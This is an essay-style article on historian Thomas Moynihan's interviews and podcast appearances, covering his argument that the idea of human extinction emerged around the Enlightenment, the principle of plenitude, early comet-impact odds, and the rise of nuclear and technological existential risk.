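# Thomas Moynihan's interviews and podcast appearances on the history of existential risk

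## Moynihan's interviews and how he tells extinction from apocalypse

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people first came to think that humanity could die out. In *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), he argued that this idea took shape during the Enlightenment and that earlier people lacked the assumptions needed to form it. He has since explained and defended the argument in several long interviews.

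An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the second part, a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened the definition to risks that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus, a newsletter about global risks, that he wanted the book to introduce a wider public to this research and to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He described his discipline, the history of ideas, as a mixture of the history of science, cultural history and the history of philosophy.

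Moynihan began the research in 2012 and turned it into a doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford. The transcript of his longest interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, dates the degree to 2018. His own biographical note on Podchaser gives 2019, which is also the date on his thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). When the book came out, he was working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, funded by a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Big Think's undated author page, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists him as an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of Antikythera, a think tank at the Berggruen Institute.

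The traceable interviews cluster in the first half of 2021. The Wow Signal released an hour with him on 4 February, according to Metacast's *Existential Risk* (2021). FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan* followed on 22 February, Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* on 22 March and Modern Wisdom in April. The 80,000 Hours episode came out in June, and its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded nearly four hours for it over two sessions. Matt Colquhoun's interview for the MIT Press Podcast, on New Books Network, and the newsletter exchange are undated, though Moynihan says in the latter that he has just finished the book. Big Think also credits him with undated appearances on CBC Radio, BBC Radio 4 and ABC Radio. 80,000 Hours and the FUTURES Podcast published full transcripts. The Hear This Idea page is an article by the hosts, Luca Righetti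 and Fin Moorhouse, who mixed what he said to them with sentences from his book and from a magazine essay.

### Four differences and a slogan

When Anti-Apocalyptus asked Moynihan what relation religious apocalypse has to existential risk, he answered, "To be blunt, none." The obvious objection is that people have told stories about the end of the world for as long as they have left records, and that extinction is one more of them.

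He distinguishes the two partly because an apocalypse has a moral point. The Greek word means an unveiling, and the "doom" in doomsday is an old word for judgement. On that day God sorts the good souls from the bad and completes the moral order of the universe. Extinction by an asteroid strike or a war that gets out of hand would have no such point, and would leave every effort to make the world better unfinished.

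An apocalypse is also settled in advance, whereas extinction may or may not happen. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours about a chronicle from the 1400s that ran from Adam and Eve to its own day and left four blank pages at the back for readers to fill in the rest of history. Churchmen might argue about how soon the end would come, but they did not doubt that it would.

Apocalypse and extinction also differ in what remains afterward. An apocalypse replaces the physical world with a hereafter inhabited by souls, whereas after extinction the physical world continues without people. Hear This Idea illustrates this with the Italian writer Giacomo Leopardi, who imagined a time after humans when "the earth doesn't feel that there is anything missing" and the rivers still flow.

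The last difference is whether people can change the outcome. Moynihan told the newsletter, "Apocalypse coddles us with certainty, but extinction calls us to action." Judgement arrives regardless of human decisions, so in his view "nothing's really at stake" in them, whereas people might prevent a catastrophe that is not certain to happen.

That contrast is too strong as stated. A Christian who expects judgement has his or her own soul at stake, though no sinner can alter the outcome for creation as a whole. Some old accounts of the end also made it depend on human conduct. The classicist Christopher Star, in The Life Cycle's *The Stories We Tell Ourselves*, cites the Greek poet Hesiod, whose Zeus will destroy the present age because people dishonour their families and the gods. But Hesiod does not consider studying the danger and preventing it, and this narrower difference is probably the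 one Moynihan needs.

He likes to sum this up by saying that apocalypse gives "a sense of an ending", while extinction is "the ending of sense". (*The Sense of an Ending* is the title of Frank Kermode's 1967 study of apocalypse and fiction.) "Sense" first refers to the feeling, familiar from novels, that a story has closed and its events now fit together, and then to meaning itself. After extinction, nobody is left to say what human life was for or to regret that it ended.

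Moynihan has backed away from the idea, which the slogan can seem to imply, that only humans matter. He told Wiblin that the book gave humanity too much unique significance. He told the FUTURES Podcast that other species, and perhaps complexity itself, may have value of their own, but that humans are the only beings we know of who can recognise such value and act on it. So the "ending of sense" is the loss of beings who can judge what is valuable, at least in our part of the universe, though much that is valuable could survive them.

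### Hard cases

In the first century BC, eighteen centuries before the idea of extinction appeared, the Roman poet Lucretius described the end of the world without divine judgement. In *De rerum natura*, he writes that the world is ageing and will one day fall apart, and that some kinds of creature have already gone. But he treats those creatures as monsters that nature had to weed out, and elsewhere he insists that "you can have no final instance of a dying kind" and that other worlds hold other peoples. Moynihan traces both remarks to the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen will happen, so that nothing possible is lost for good. An ending without a god or a purpose therefore isn't extinction in Moynihan's sense unless it is also final. His slogan doesn't make this clear, but irreversibility matters at least as much to his argument as meaning does.

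The Aztecs held that they lived under the fifth and last sun, and Moynihan has seen scholars claim that no further universe was to follow, which would supply the finality that Lucretius lacks. Human action also mattered in Aztec myth, but because human sacrifice kept the cosmos going, the cosmos could hardly carry on, indifferent, without humans. He told 80,000 Hours that he had yet to find any earlier mythology or religion that combined real losses of value, a physical world that continues aimlessly, and a human end that might mean nothing. This doesn't rule one out, and his book kept to the Western tradition, partly because he found much less scholarship on other traditions in the languages he can handle.

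Moynihan's idea of extinction also differs from the Romantic interest in ruins, which imagines someone left to look at them. Romantic poets began brooding over fallen civilisations around 1800, just when speculation about extinction began. He told the FUTURES Podcast that the pleasure of such a scene lies in feeling that "it's not my history, but it's still someone's". In disaster films, too, someone remains, whether a few survivors wading through a drowned New York or aliens and posthumans who turn up later. He could think of barely any film in which everyone disappears and the world goes on. He asked how you would "narrativise the end of all narration", and suspected that such a film would be boring.

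That question raises a problem for Moynihan's own favourite example, Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic destroys humanity while governments try and fail to contain it. In Byron's poem "Darkness", from a decade earlier, the whole living world freezes along with us, but in Shelley's novel the plants and animals flourish. Moynihan admires the lack of "cosmic pomp and circumstance", and even finds it fitting that so much of the novel concerns people's rather dull private lives before everything stops. Yet Shelley's narrator, Lionel Verney, is still alive on the last page, which makes the book a last-man scenario by the standard Moynihan applies to cinema. A preface also presents the story as a prophecy from the cave of the Sibyl. Moynihan presumably still counts the book because the plague has no purpose and the rest of nature carries on without us.

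Moynihan has also called Shelley's novel "the first English language novel-length treatment" of human extinction and, later in the same interview, the first novel about human extinction in a modern sense. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *Le Dernier Homme* had appeared in France in 1805. In that book the soil and the human race have grown barren, and God sends Adam to persuade the last man to give up his partner, so that the world can end and the dead can rise. Moynihan's first claim holds because Grainville wrote in French. The second holds only because Grainville's ending has a divine purpose, which makes it an apocalypse by Moynihan's definition. That exclusion seems fair, but it means that Shelley's priority depends on his definition as well as on the dates.

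The distinction is harder to apply to religious people today than to poets of the past. Moynihan told Wiblin that existential risk remains "absolutely incompatible" with the wider claims of religion, but admitted that he was speculating and doesn't talk to many religious people. Wiblin said he knows some who worry about extinction much as he does. They believe God gave humans free will and does not step in to end poverty, so God may not stop an asteroid either. Moynihan largely conceded the point. He said he had met people who thought like this, and he called the view Miltonian, after the line in *Paradise Lost* where God describes humanity as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". On this view, if humanity really could have stood, it must also be able to fail, and failing could include letting nature wipe it out.

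This concession is significant because it means a Christian can consistently accept extinction as a real possibility and work to prevent it. But they would find it hard to accept the second half of the slogan, since God would still be there to make sense of things.

### How he reads the record

Moynihan distinguishes the "unthought", which nobody in a given period wrote down, from the "unthinkable", which nobody at the time could have thought. He often makes the second, stronger claim. Texts that don't mention an idea, however many there are, can't prove that it was unthinkable. To show that, he has to identify a concept the idea depends on and show that people at the time did not yet have it.

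Moynihan uses the term "false friends" for passages that seem to contain the idea of extinction but don't. Linguists use it for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, and his example is the German *Gift*, which means poison. Such passages often misled him early on. Roman naturalists, for instance, recorded the disappearance of a plant used as a contraceptive, after demand outran supply. This reads like a report of an extinction, but they took every loss to be local or temporary. To avoid such mistakes he keeps reading, since the sentence that reveals what an author meant may come fifty pages later. He can search recent texts for "extinction" and related words, but he goes through older ones by hand, and he relies on translations and specialists for ancient Greek, which he can't read.

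This approach is risky because a critic who can call any awkward passage a false friend will never meet a counterexample, and authors do sometimes contradict themselves. So it matters what Moynihan would accept as a refutation. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said that his confidence in evolution would be shaken by "a Precambrian rabbit", meaning a mammal in rocks far older than any mammal. The equivalent for Moynihan would be a writer from 300 BC whose discussion of humanity's future was as insightful or detailed as Toby Ord's.

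He admitted that this makes his claim very hard to refute. It surely does, since Ord had nuclear physics and probability theory to draw on. A fairer test would require only a single page from antiquity saying that humans will die out once, everywhere, and that the world will then continue to no purpose. Lucretius comes close to saying this.

Moynihan takes the comparison with fossils further, arguing that although most animals and most thoughts left no trace, the overall shape of each record is still visible. He also borrows a caution from palaeontology, known as the Signor–Lipps effect. Because the fossil record is patchy, one should never take the earliest known fossil for the first of its kind, or the latest for the last. He therefore doesn't expect to find the first appearance of any deep background assumption. He made an exception for *The Last Man*, and the case of Grainville shows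 how risky that was.

The gaps also aren't random, since, as Wiblin pointed out, almost nothing by women or slaves survives from the ancient world. Moynihan replied that people living from day to day probably weren't asking whether species exist on other planets. He may be right, but this is a guess, and it matters much more for a claim about what people could think than for a claim about what educated men wrote.

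Wiblin asked how far to trust this kind of work, on a scale with chemistry near the top and psychology some way below it. Moynihan answered that the field has nothing like scientists' shared methods of catching errors, and that one should "distrust it as much as you do when you're reading moral philosophy". Historians also choose what their stories are for. Followers of Marx, Nietzsche and Freud trace present-day beliefs to irrational origins in order to weaken them, while Moynihan looks for places where people plainly came to understand something better. He had already told Anti-Apocalyptus that history is "the forging of an active argument for actions in the present". That is a reason to read his histories as arguments, especially since he did much of this work at an institute devoted to preventing extinction.

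### Rival histories

Émile P. Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, covers much of the same history as Moynihan from the opposing side of that debate in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres starts with the Presocratics, the earliest Greek philosophers. One of them, Xenophanes, taught that the land periodically sinks into the sea and drowns everyone, after which people arise again. Torres counts this as an early idea of human extinction, if a temporary one, while Moynihan thinks it only resembles that idea, so here they differ mainly over what "extinction" means.

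Their other disagreements are more substantial. Torres argues that Christianity played a leading part in blocking the idea of human extinction, and dates the break to the nineteenth century, when faith was weakening and the physics of the 1850s implied that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable. Moynihan dates it earlier, to the decades around 1800, and says that "religiosity is not the key", because irreligious writers such as Lucretius and the Arab poet Al-Ma'arri also failed to grasp extinction. This is a good argument that loss of faith wasn't sufficient for the idea to emerge, but it doesn't rule out that loss of faith was necessary, which Moynihan accepts it may have been.

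In *Elites Against Extinction*, Tyler Harper (2021) objects to what Moynihan's history leaves out. He argues that no nineteenth-century text in English did more to change thinking about human extinction than Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, because it made extinction seem ordinary and gradual, and therefore something to plan against. The people who planned against it were very often eugenicists. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world", and in the 1930s the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenics. Harper says that the word "eugenics" never occurs in *X-Risk*, and calls the omission intentional.

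Moynihan tells interviewers that Victorians feared degeneration more than extinction, but he treats these as separate worries. The writers Harper discusses connected them, believing that the breeding of the "unfit" would end civilisation and perhaps the species. If Harper is right, part of what Moynihan counts as growing insight into extinction was also a fear of the wrong people having children, and a history of the discovery ought to include this.

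Other writers see apocalyptic thought continuing in present-day talk of existential risk. History Extra's *Our long obsession with the end of the world*, an interview with Dorian Lynskey about the book *Everything Must Go* (2024), places asteroids, climate change and AI in a single long history of apocalyptic thought. Star draws a more specific parallel. He agrees with Moynihan that Greeks and Romans tried to accept the end and made no plans to avoid it. But he thinks present-day talk of existential risk repeats a very old plot, in which humanity stands at a critical moment and, if it passes the test, enters a golden age.

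This makes Moynihan's "none" slightly too strong, and he was less absolute with Wiblin. He granted that fire and ice keep returning as ways for the world to end, and that people in every period tend to think their own time the most important. On the FUTURES Podcast, he defended the distinction by saying that a prediction, unlike a prophecy, is designed so that people can tell if it is wrong. That difference separates the two as claims about the world, but it explains less about why people find them gripping. A respectable forecast may still grip people partly because it resembles the older story of apocalypse.

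## Why he thinks extinction was once inconceivable, and what changed

Moynihan's case that earlier people could not have formed the idea of extinction depends mainly on the principle of plenitude, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Moynihan described three versions of the principle to 80,000 Hours. The weakest is that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger version is that it will happen reliably and repeatedly. The strongest is that everything that can happen is happening now and always will be.

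### The argument for return

Moynihan thinks the principle comes from an older definition of "possible". Philosophers today usually call something possible if it involves no contradiction, whether or not it ever occurs. For most of Western history, he says, people called something possible if it sometimes happens, and "sometimes" included the future as well as the past. By that definition, humans are possible because they exist now, so if they died out they would eventually exist again, and no loss of humanity would be final.

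As first stated, this argument is missing a premise. If "possible" only means "happens at some time", humanity could appear once and never return. The argument also requires that whatever is possible stays possible, so that anything possible yesterday must still happen at some time from today on. Moynihan supplies this premise later in the interview, when he says that on the old view anything achievable now will always be achievable. In effect, he needs the middle version of plenitude, because the weakest doesn't imply that humans would return.

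Moynihan mainly cites Aristotle, who wrote in *De Caelo* that "anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable". Moynihan takes this to mean that if a species could vanish forever, it would already have done so. Aristotle was discussing whether the heavens could perish, but he held elsewhere that kinds of animal are everlasting, although each animal dies.

This reasoning doesn't require a god, so atheism alone didn't end it, as Lucretius shows. Christian writers usually added that God had made the world as full of good things as it could be. Pagan writers could be indifferent to humanity and still expect it to return. Moynihan suspects that the old definition is the more natural one, and he would like psychologists to test this.

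### Why nothing could get better

If everything recurs, anything valuable that is lost will eventually return. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that each art and science has probably been developed as far as possible many times, and has perished again. Hear This Idea also quotes the words "infinitely often" as coming from that book, but they are from his *Meteorology*. Moynihan also credits Aristotle with the idea that we may be living before the Trojan War, since it will happen again. That remark is in the *Problems*, which scholars now attribute mostly to Aristotle's followers.

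Augustine held a view of value similar to Aristotle's, but for a different reason. He rejected cyclical history, because Christ died only once, so he did not share Aristotle's argument. He wrote in the *Enchiridion* that the goodness of created things can grow or shrink, but that an "immutable good" governs them all. In his view, the whole only seems to lose anything because we see so little of it. The belief therefore rested on at least two arguments, one about what is possible and one about what a good God would allow.

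Moynihan calls the shared conclusion invariable value, the belief that the total good in the universe can neither increase nor decrease. A person might become more virtuous or a city might fall, but an equal loss or gain elsewhere would balance it. This rules out lasting progress as well as lasting loss, since people can at best regain a level that others have already reached. Nicholas of Autrecourt, a medieval philosopher, argued that the world must always be equally perfect, because any variation would bring imperfection into God's creation. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley still defended mosquitoes and mice on the ground that they fill places without people and so keep the value in the world from falling too low.

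Moynihan first called this belief "indestructible value". He changed the name because Toby Ord pointed out that it conveys that good can't be lost, but not that it can't be increased.

Wiblin suggested a plainer explanation, that the ancients didn't expect progress because technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Moynihan agreed that this was a good "ground-level explanation", but said he wanted to show that the idea was unthinkable. The plainer explanation may still account for much of what he found.

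### Other suns, other people

In the medieval picture, angels occupied each of the spheres around the Earth and devils occupied its core, so no region was without minds. The belief that the universe was full of minds survived after Copernicus moved the Earth from its centre. Astronomers who now took the stars for suns reasoned that those suns had planets and that the planets had people. Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that some of the best scientists of the period insisted that these people had the same geometry as us and lived in houses. A few allowed that they might be crustaceans, though still walking on two legs.

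He calls this conceptual inertia, the survival of an old assumption inside a theory that seems to have replaced it. His example is the eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon, who asked whether it wasn't worthier to suppose that rational beings exist everywhere than to reduce the universe to "a profound solitude" and "frightful masses of inanimate matter". Buffon supposed the planets were inhabited because he thought the alternative was unworthy, and he offered no observations of them.

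This belief led to what Moynihan calls cosmic nonchalance, an indifference to Earth's destruction on the grounds that human-like beings live elsewhere or will return. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733), for example, God watches with the same eye "now a bubble burst, and now a world". Buffon shared the belief but is a less clear example of the indifference, because he thought that the Earth was cooling and proposed keeping it habitable for longer by raising more livestock, whose bodies would warm it.

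### Logic, bones and old rocks

In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) credits the change to geology, probability and demography, which led people to think of humanity as one vulnerable species. In the interviews he starts earlier, with late medieval logic. Theologians disliked Aristotle's world because everything in it had to be as it was, which seemed to limit God's freedom. They worked out a logic in which something is possible if it is coherent, even if it never happens. Historians give much of the credit for this to John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308.

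This is hard to square with Moynihan's dates. If the old definition was what made extinction unthinkable, educated Europeans could have thought of it from about 1300, yet he places the idea in the decades around 1800. Something else must have sustained the belief in between. Leibniz, whom Moynihan counts as a believer in plenitude "in his own way", plainly had the newer idea of possibility, since his God chooses the best of many possible worlds and leaves the rest unmade. The moral objection to waste survived, however. Extinction in those five centuries seems better described as "hard to believe" than "unthinkable".

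The moral objection weakened when Enlightenment philosophers, above all Hume and Kant, began to separate how the world is from how it ought to be. Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that "'waste' is a value judgement", so the thought that an empty planet would be a waste of space is no evidence that it is inhabited. People only had to stop assuming without evidence that other planets were inhabited; they did not have to discover that they were empty. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants, but in treating the question as a bet he accepted that he could be wrong.

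Meanwhile, fossils were providing evidence that species can die out permanently. Scholars had once explained fossils as jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like shells, until Leonardo da Vinci and a few others argued that they were the remains of animals. Many matched no known creature. Around 1700, the English naturalist John Ray answered that these animals must still be alive somewhere nobody had looked, such as the sea floor. The dodo died out in the 1600s, but people still assumed such losses were local (biologists call this extirpation), and nobody realised it was gone everywhere until about two hundred years later.

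Ray's answer worked better for shells than for the enormous bones that people dug up in Siberia and the Americas during the 1700s. Thomas Jefferson still expected to find live mammoths in unexplored America, and argued in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that no kind of animal had ever died out. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared mammoth jaws with those of living elephants and showed that the two were different species. Moynihan dates the scientific consensus on extinction to that decade. This is slightly early, since Cuvier's colleague Lamarck was still arguing in 1809 that most of the missing species had turned into living ones.

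Geologists also found deep layers of rock with no fossils in them. Moynihan thinks this mattered for two reasons. If life on Earth had a beginning, earlier people hadn't had an eternity in which to achieve everything, so human intelligence was new and might do something new. And if life wasn't permanent even here, there was little reason to expect it everywhere else. Microscopic life later turned out to be nearly as old as the planet, but complex life is recent. Not everyone drew these conclusions; Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather, thought living things had produced the rocks, so life came first.

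Astronomers found Ceres in 1801 and Pallas in 1802, between Mars and Jupiter, and some took them for pieces of a shattered planet. On the FUTURES Podcast, Moynihan called them comets and dated them "towards the end of the 1800s", presumably a slip for the end of the 1700s. The idea of a ruined world so close to ours disturbed William Godwin, Mary Shelley's father, because he believed God left no region of matter uninhabited.

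### Comets and odds

Probability let people treat the end of humanity as something that might or might not happen. Moynihan connects probability with the medieval logic. To see the throw of a die as one outcome out of six, you have to accept that the other five were possible but didn't happen. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose book *The Emergence of Probability* shaped Moynihan's method, dates the modern concept to around 1660 (Moynihan said 1600). Moynihan added that newer research has found merchants reasoning in much the same way in the 1300s.

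The earliest odds Moynihan has found for a disaster that could end humanity come from the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande, in 1773. Lalande put the chance that a comet whose path crosses the Earth's orbit would hit the Earth at 1 in 76,000, according to a 2025 essay on Big Think; Moynihan remembered 73,000. The chance is small because both bodies are tiny compared with the orbit, so the Earth will rarely be at the crossing when the comet gets there. Lalande was more worried about near misses, which he thought could raise tidal waves thousands of metres high, and he put their chance at 1 in 8,000. After allowing for the fact that most comets never cross our orbit, and guessing that there were 300 comets, he estimated the chance of a dangerous near miss at 1 in 64,000 a year, which he considered too small to fear.

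By 1810 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers had converted such odds into average intervals of about 4 million years between close approaches and 220 million years between collisions. Moynihan gave the collision figure correctly but put the interval between close approaches at 4,000 years.

If comets hit us at random and at a constant rate, the next collision could come at any time, even if the average interval is 220 million years. The chance of at least one collision within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average interval. That is about 1 in 2.2 million for the next century and about 63% for the next 220 million years, which leaves a 37% chance of no collision in that time. If none has come by then, the chance for the following century is still 1 in 2.2 million, because it doesn't depend on how long ago the last collision was.

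Moynihan says the public mistook these average intervals for predicted dates. His example is the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, who set a story about an approaching comet in the year 4338 (Moynihan recalled 4438). Odoevsky seems to have got the year by counting forward from the 1830s, using another of Olbers's estimates, that Biela's comet would pass very close about every 2,500 years. That treats an average interval as a fixed one, although Odoevsky had to choose some year for his story.

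Moynihan also blames poor understanding of probability for the panic in Paris in 1773, but most Parisians hadn't seen Lalande's odds, so they can't have misread them. Lalande never delivered the paper he had planned to read to the Academy of Sciences that April, but its title alone started a rumour that a comet was about to destroy the Earth. The historian Ampollini (2018) writes that Lalande called a collision "possible" and the public took this to mean that it was likely, even imminent. That inference is rather close to the principle of plenitude, which holds that whatever can happen will happen.

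Probability theory did not refute the principle of plenitude, though. Laplace pointed out that a small yearly chance can become very great over a long succession of ages. If time is endless and the odds stay constant, anything with a chance above zero is practically certain to happen, as the principle holds. This no longer follows if time is limited, so Moynihan gives a lot of weight to what he calls "enormous finitudes", the discovery that the past and the habitable future are immensely long but not endless.

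Comets were also an easy case for estimating odds, because astronomers could count them. Giving odds for something that has never happened requires treating probability as a degree of belief. Moynihan notes that many scientists dismissed this as unscientific until after the Second World War.

### Returning iguanodons

Scientists could accept that species die out and still assume that gains and losses balance. The geologist Charles Lyell held that geologists should explain the Earth's past only by causes that can be seen at work today, a rule known as uniformitarianism. He took the rule so far that he thought every loss needed a matching gain at some other time. According to Moynihan, Lyell said that iguanodons and ichthyosaurs would one day reappear. In *Principles of Geology* (1830), Lyell wrote only that they "might", if the old climate came back, and he meant genera, so similar animals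 rather than the same species. Moynihan attributes Lyell's view to a taste for simple theories and the prestige of Newton's physics, in which every process can run backwards.

Darwin took over Lyell's gradualism. He kept the older view that species appear and disappear at about the same rate, though he did not expect lost species to return, and he thought that mass extinctions were an illusion created by gaps in the fossil record. In *On the Origin of Species*, he admits that the end of the ammonites looks "wonderfully sudden", but suggests that a slow decline is hidden in ages that left no rock. Many Victorians found this view of extinction comforting because it implied that a species as successful as ours could only give way to better descendants. Moynihan finds the same attitude in the scorn that even palaeontologists used to show for dinosaurs, as if the animals had deserved to die out.

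As late as 1940, the geologist Kirtley Mather called pictures of a deadly comet "products of a vivid imagination". In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez reported a layer of iridium in rocks from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, and they argued that an impact had caused the extinction. Geologists later found a crater of the right age. After this, it was respectable to say that a well-adapted species could die out through bad luck. Moynihan thinks uniformitarian dogma had delayed the understanding of mass extinctions by about a century. Dogma surely played a part, but Darwin's contemporaries also had no instrument that could detect iridium at a few parts per billion.

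### The four phases

Moynihan gave Anti-Apocalyptus a summary of the whole history in four phases:

- Indestructible value, from prehistory to the 1600s, when people couldn't conceive of a world without human minds.
- Cosmic nonchalance, from the 1600s to the 1800s, when they could imagine the destruction of planets but expected humans to exist elsewhere or come back.
- Cosmic loneliness, from the 1800s to 1950, when they gradually realised that much of the universe may be empty.
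- Astronomical value, since 1950, when they began to think that humanity, by surviving and spreading, could greatly increase the value in an apparently empty region of space.

The period when extinction was inconceivable has no clear start or end. In the 1840s the popular science writer Robert Chambers still thought life's purpose was to fill every vacant space with some creature capable of enjoyment. Later in the century the physicists Kelvin and Helmholtz suggested that life had always existed and drifted from planet to planet. Nobody can know what prehistoric people could conceive, since they left no texts.

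### Was plenitude really so widespread?

Wiblin asked whether other scholars think Moynihan overstates this. Moynihan replied that among those who have studied the question "there isn't any dispute" that plenitude was the main way of interpreting the world until the late Middle Ages. He cited Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish philosopher who he said began research into the history of these logical ideas, and the historians of logic who followed him. He said these scholars disagree about how different thinkers used plenitude.

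But they do dispute it in Aristotle's case. Lovejoy thought that Aristotle rejected plenitude, and Hintikka argued against him. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle says that a cloak could be cut up although it will in fact wear out first, which looks like a possibility that never happens. Those who side with Hintikka can answer that the principle applies to kinds of event, not single objects, and people do cut up cloaks. Moynihan can use this answer too, because extinction is the loss of a kind.

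The Stoics are harder to fit into Moynihan's explanation. Around 300 BC Diodorus Cronus defined the possible as what either is or will be true, which is nearly the definition Moynihan attributes to everyone. Cicero reports in *On Fate* that the Stoic Chrysippus rejected it, arguing that a jewel can break even if it never will. So at least some ancient philosophers had another idea of possibility about fifteen centuries before Scotus. Yet Chrysippus also taught that the world burns and forms again with the same people in it, so he believed in return without accepting the definition Moynihan uses to explain that belief. Moynihan is probably right that belief in return was very common among the writers he studies, but his explanation for it is too simple.

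### What if the universe is infinite?

The other objection, which a listener had suggested to Wiblin, is that plenitude may be true after all. If space is infinite, or if quantum events keep splitting the world into branches, there could be any number of humans elsewhere. Moynihan said he was open to this, and that physicists had never really abandoned the idea. He compared cosmic nonchalance with what Nick Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis". An infinite universe may contain infinite good and infinite bad, and adding or removing a finite amount leaves both infinite, so it can seem that nothing anyone does makes a difference.

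He answers that the part of the universe we can affect is almost certainly finite, because relativity limits how far any influence can travel. Within that part, a history with as many accidents as ours is very unlikely to happen twice. Similarly, he says that even if other possible worlds are real in some sense, this shouldn't change how anyone who cares about consequences behaves in ours. Wiblin added that most of an infinite universe would be barren, which is not the abundance that earlier believers had in mind.

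This works as advice, because nothing we do can help or harm people we can never reach. But Moynihan concedes more about the history than he acknowledges. If there are humans elsewhere, the end of humanity on Earth would not be extinction in his full sense, and the writers he calls nonchalant would have been right about the facts, though they had no evidence for them. They would still have been wrong to conclude that the loss of the Earth doesn't matter. Few people would think the destruction of a city didn't matter because there was a similar one on another continent.

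## What he says about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and AI

Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that people have worried since about 1750 that nature might wipe out humanity, but only since about 1900 that humans might do it themselves. He knows of a few exceptions. The timeline on Hear This Idea, which comes largely from his book, credits Vladimir Odoevsky with the first speculation about humanity killing itself, in 1844. In Odoevsky's story "The Last Suicide", a starving and overcrowded human race deliberately blows up the Earth.

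After the First World War, intellectuals and politicians began to talk about the species destroying itself with mechanised armies or engineered diseases. This still seemed remote, Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus, because nobody had a weapon that could do it. Nuclear weapons changed that, and extinction became "a policy issue" for the first time. He places the hydrogen bomb in the Second World War, but the wartime weapon was the atomic bomb, and the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. The hydrogen bomb raised a different fear, that a "cobalt bomb" could in theory spread enough radioactive dust to kill everyone.

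When the newsletter asked which risks are most urgent, Moynihan chose human-made, technological ones, and named nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI as the dangers that followed the bomb. He cited a paper on natural risks, presumably *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the real risk is probably lower. This estimate could be biased because only survivors can make it, but according to the paper the bias is unlikely to matter much. Nuclear weapons are only about eighty years old and the other technologies are newer, so a similar calculation tells us far less about them. Our long survival is therefore no reason to think these technologies are safe, though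 this doesn't show that they are very dangerous.

### Why killing everyone is far worse than killing 99 percent

Moynihan thinks the idea of extinction was still unclear for most of the Cold War, when people talked interchangeably about the end of the West, of civilisation and of the species. He blames scope neglect, the tendency to stop noticing differences between quantities once they are all enormous.

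He thinks two developments sharpened the idea in the 1980s. One was the scientific theory of nuclear winter. Carl Sagan and other scientists argued that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the whole planet. (Moynihan calls this a mechanism of "nuclear fallout", but fallout is radioactive dust, and the danger here is crop failure.) The theory was the first detailed account of how a war could kill people everywhere, including in countries that no bomb had hit. It is much less clear whether such a war could kill everyone. In 2012 the climate scientist Luke Oman, who had helped to model one of the worst cases, put the chance of that at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

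The other development was a moral argument, which Moynihan says Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the disarmament activist Jonathan Schell reached at about the same time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the second step, from 99% to 100%, was much bigger than the first, though he expected most people to disagree. They would be right if only the living counted, because the first step kills 99 times as many people. But the Earth will stay habitable for a very long time, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the survivors of the 99% war could carry it on. If nobody survives, everyone who might have lived later is lost too.

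Sagan estimated in 1983 that some 500 trillion people were still to come if the population stayed at 5 billion, people lived for 100 years and humanity lasted for 10 million years. Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), treated the stakes of extinction as infinite, and wrote that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Sagan's approach suits Moynihan's history better, since Moynihan thinks people made progress by learning to reason about huge but finite quantities. If the stakes are infinite, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is as bad as a one-in-two risk, so there is no basis for choosing between them.

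The argument was less new than Moynihan's account of the 1980s suggests. As Hear This Idea notes, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that failing to prevent extinction "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes". Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Sidgwick and the economist Francis Edgeworth were among the first to care about future people impartially, rather than as continuations of their own family or clan. When Sidgwick was writing, however, no government could cause extinction within hours.

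Some philosophers reject the argument because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born aren't worse off. On this view, the deaths of the last 1% of people add only 1% to the harm. Parfit objects in the same book that this view could leave nobody two centuries from now with grounds to complain about a policy that ruins the environment. Such a policy also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so everyone alive by then may be someone who would not have existed without it.

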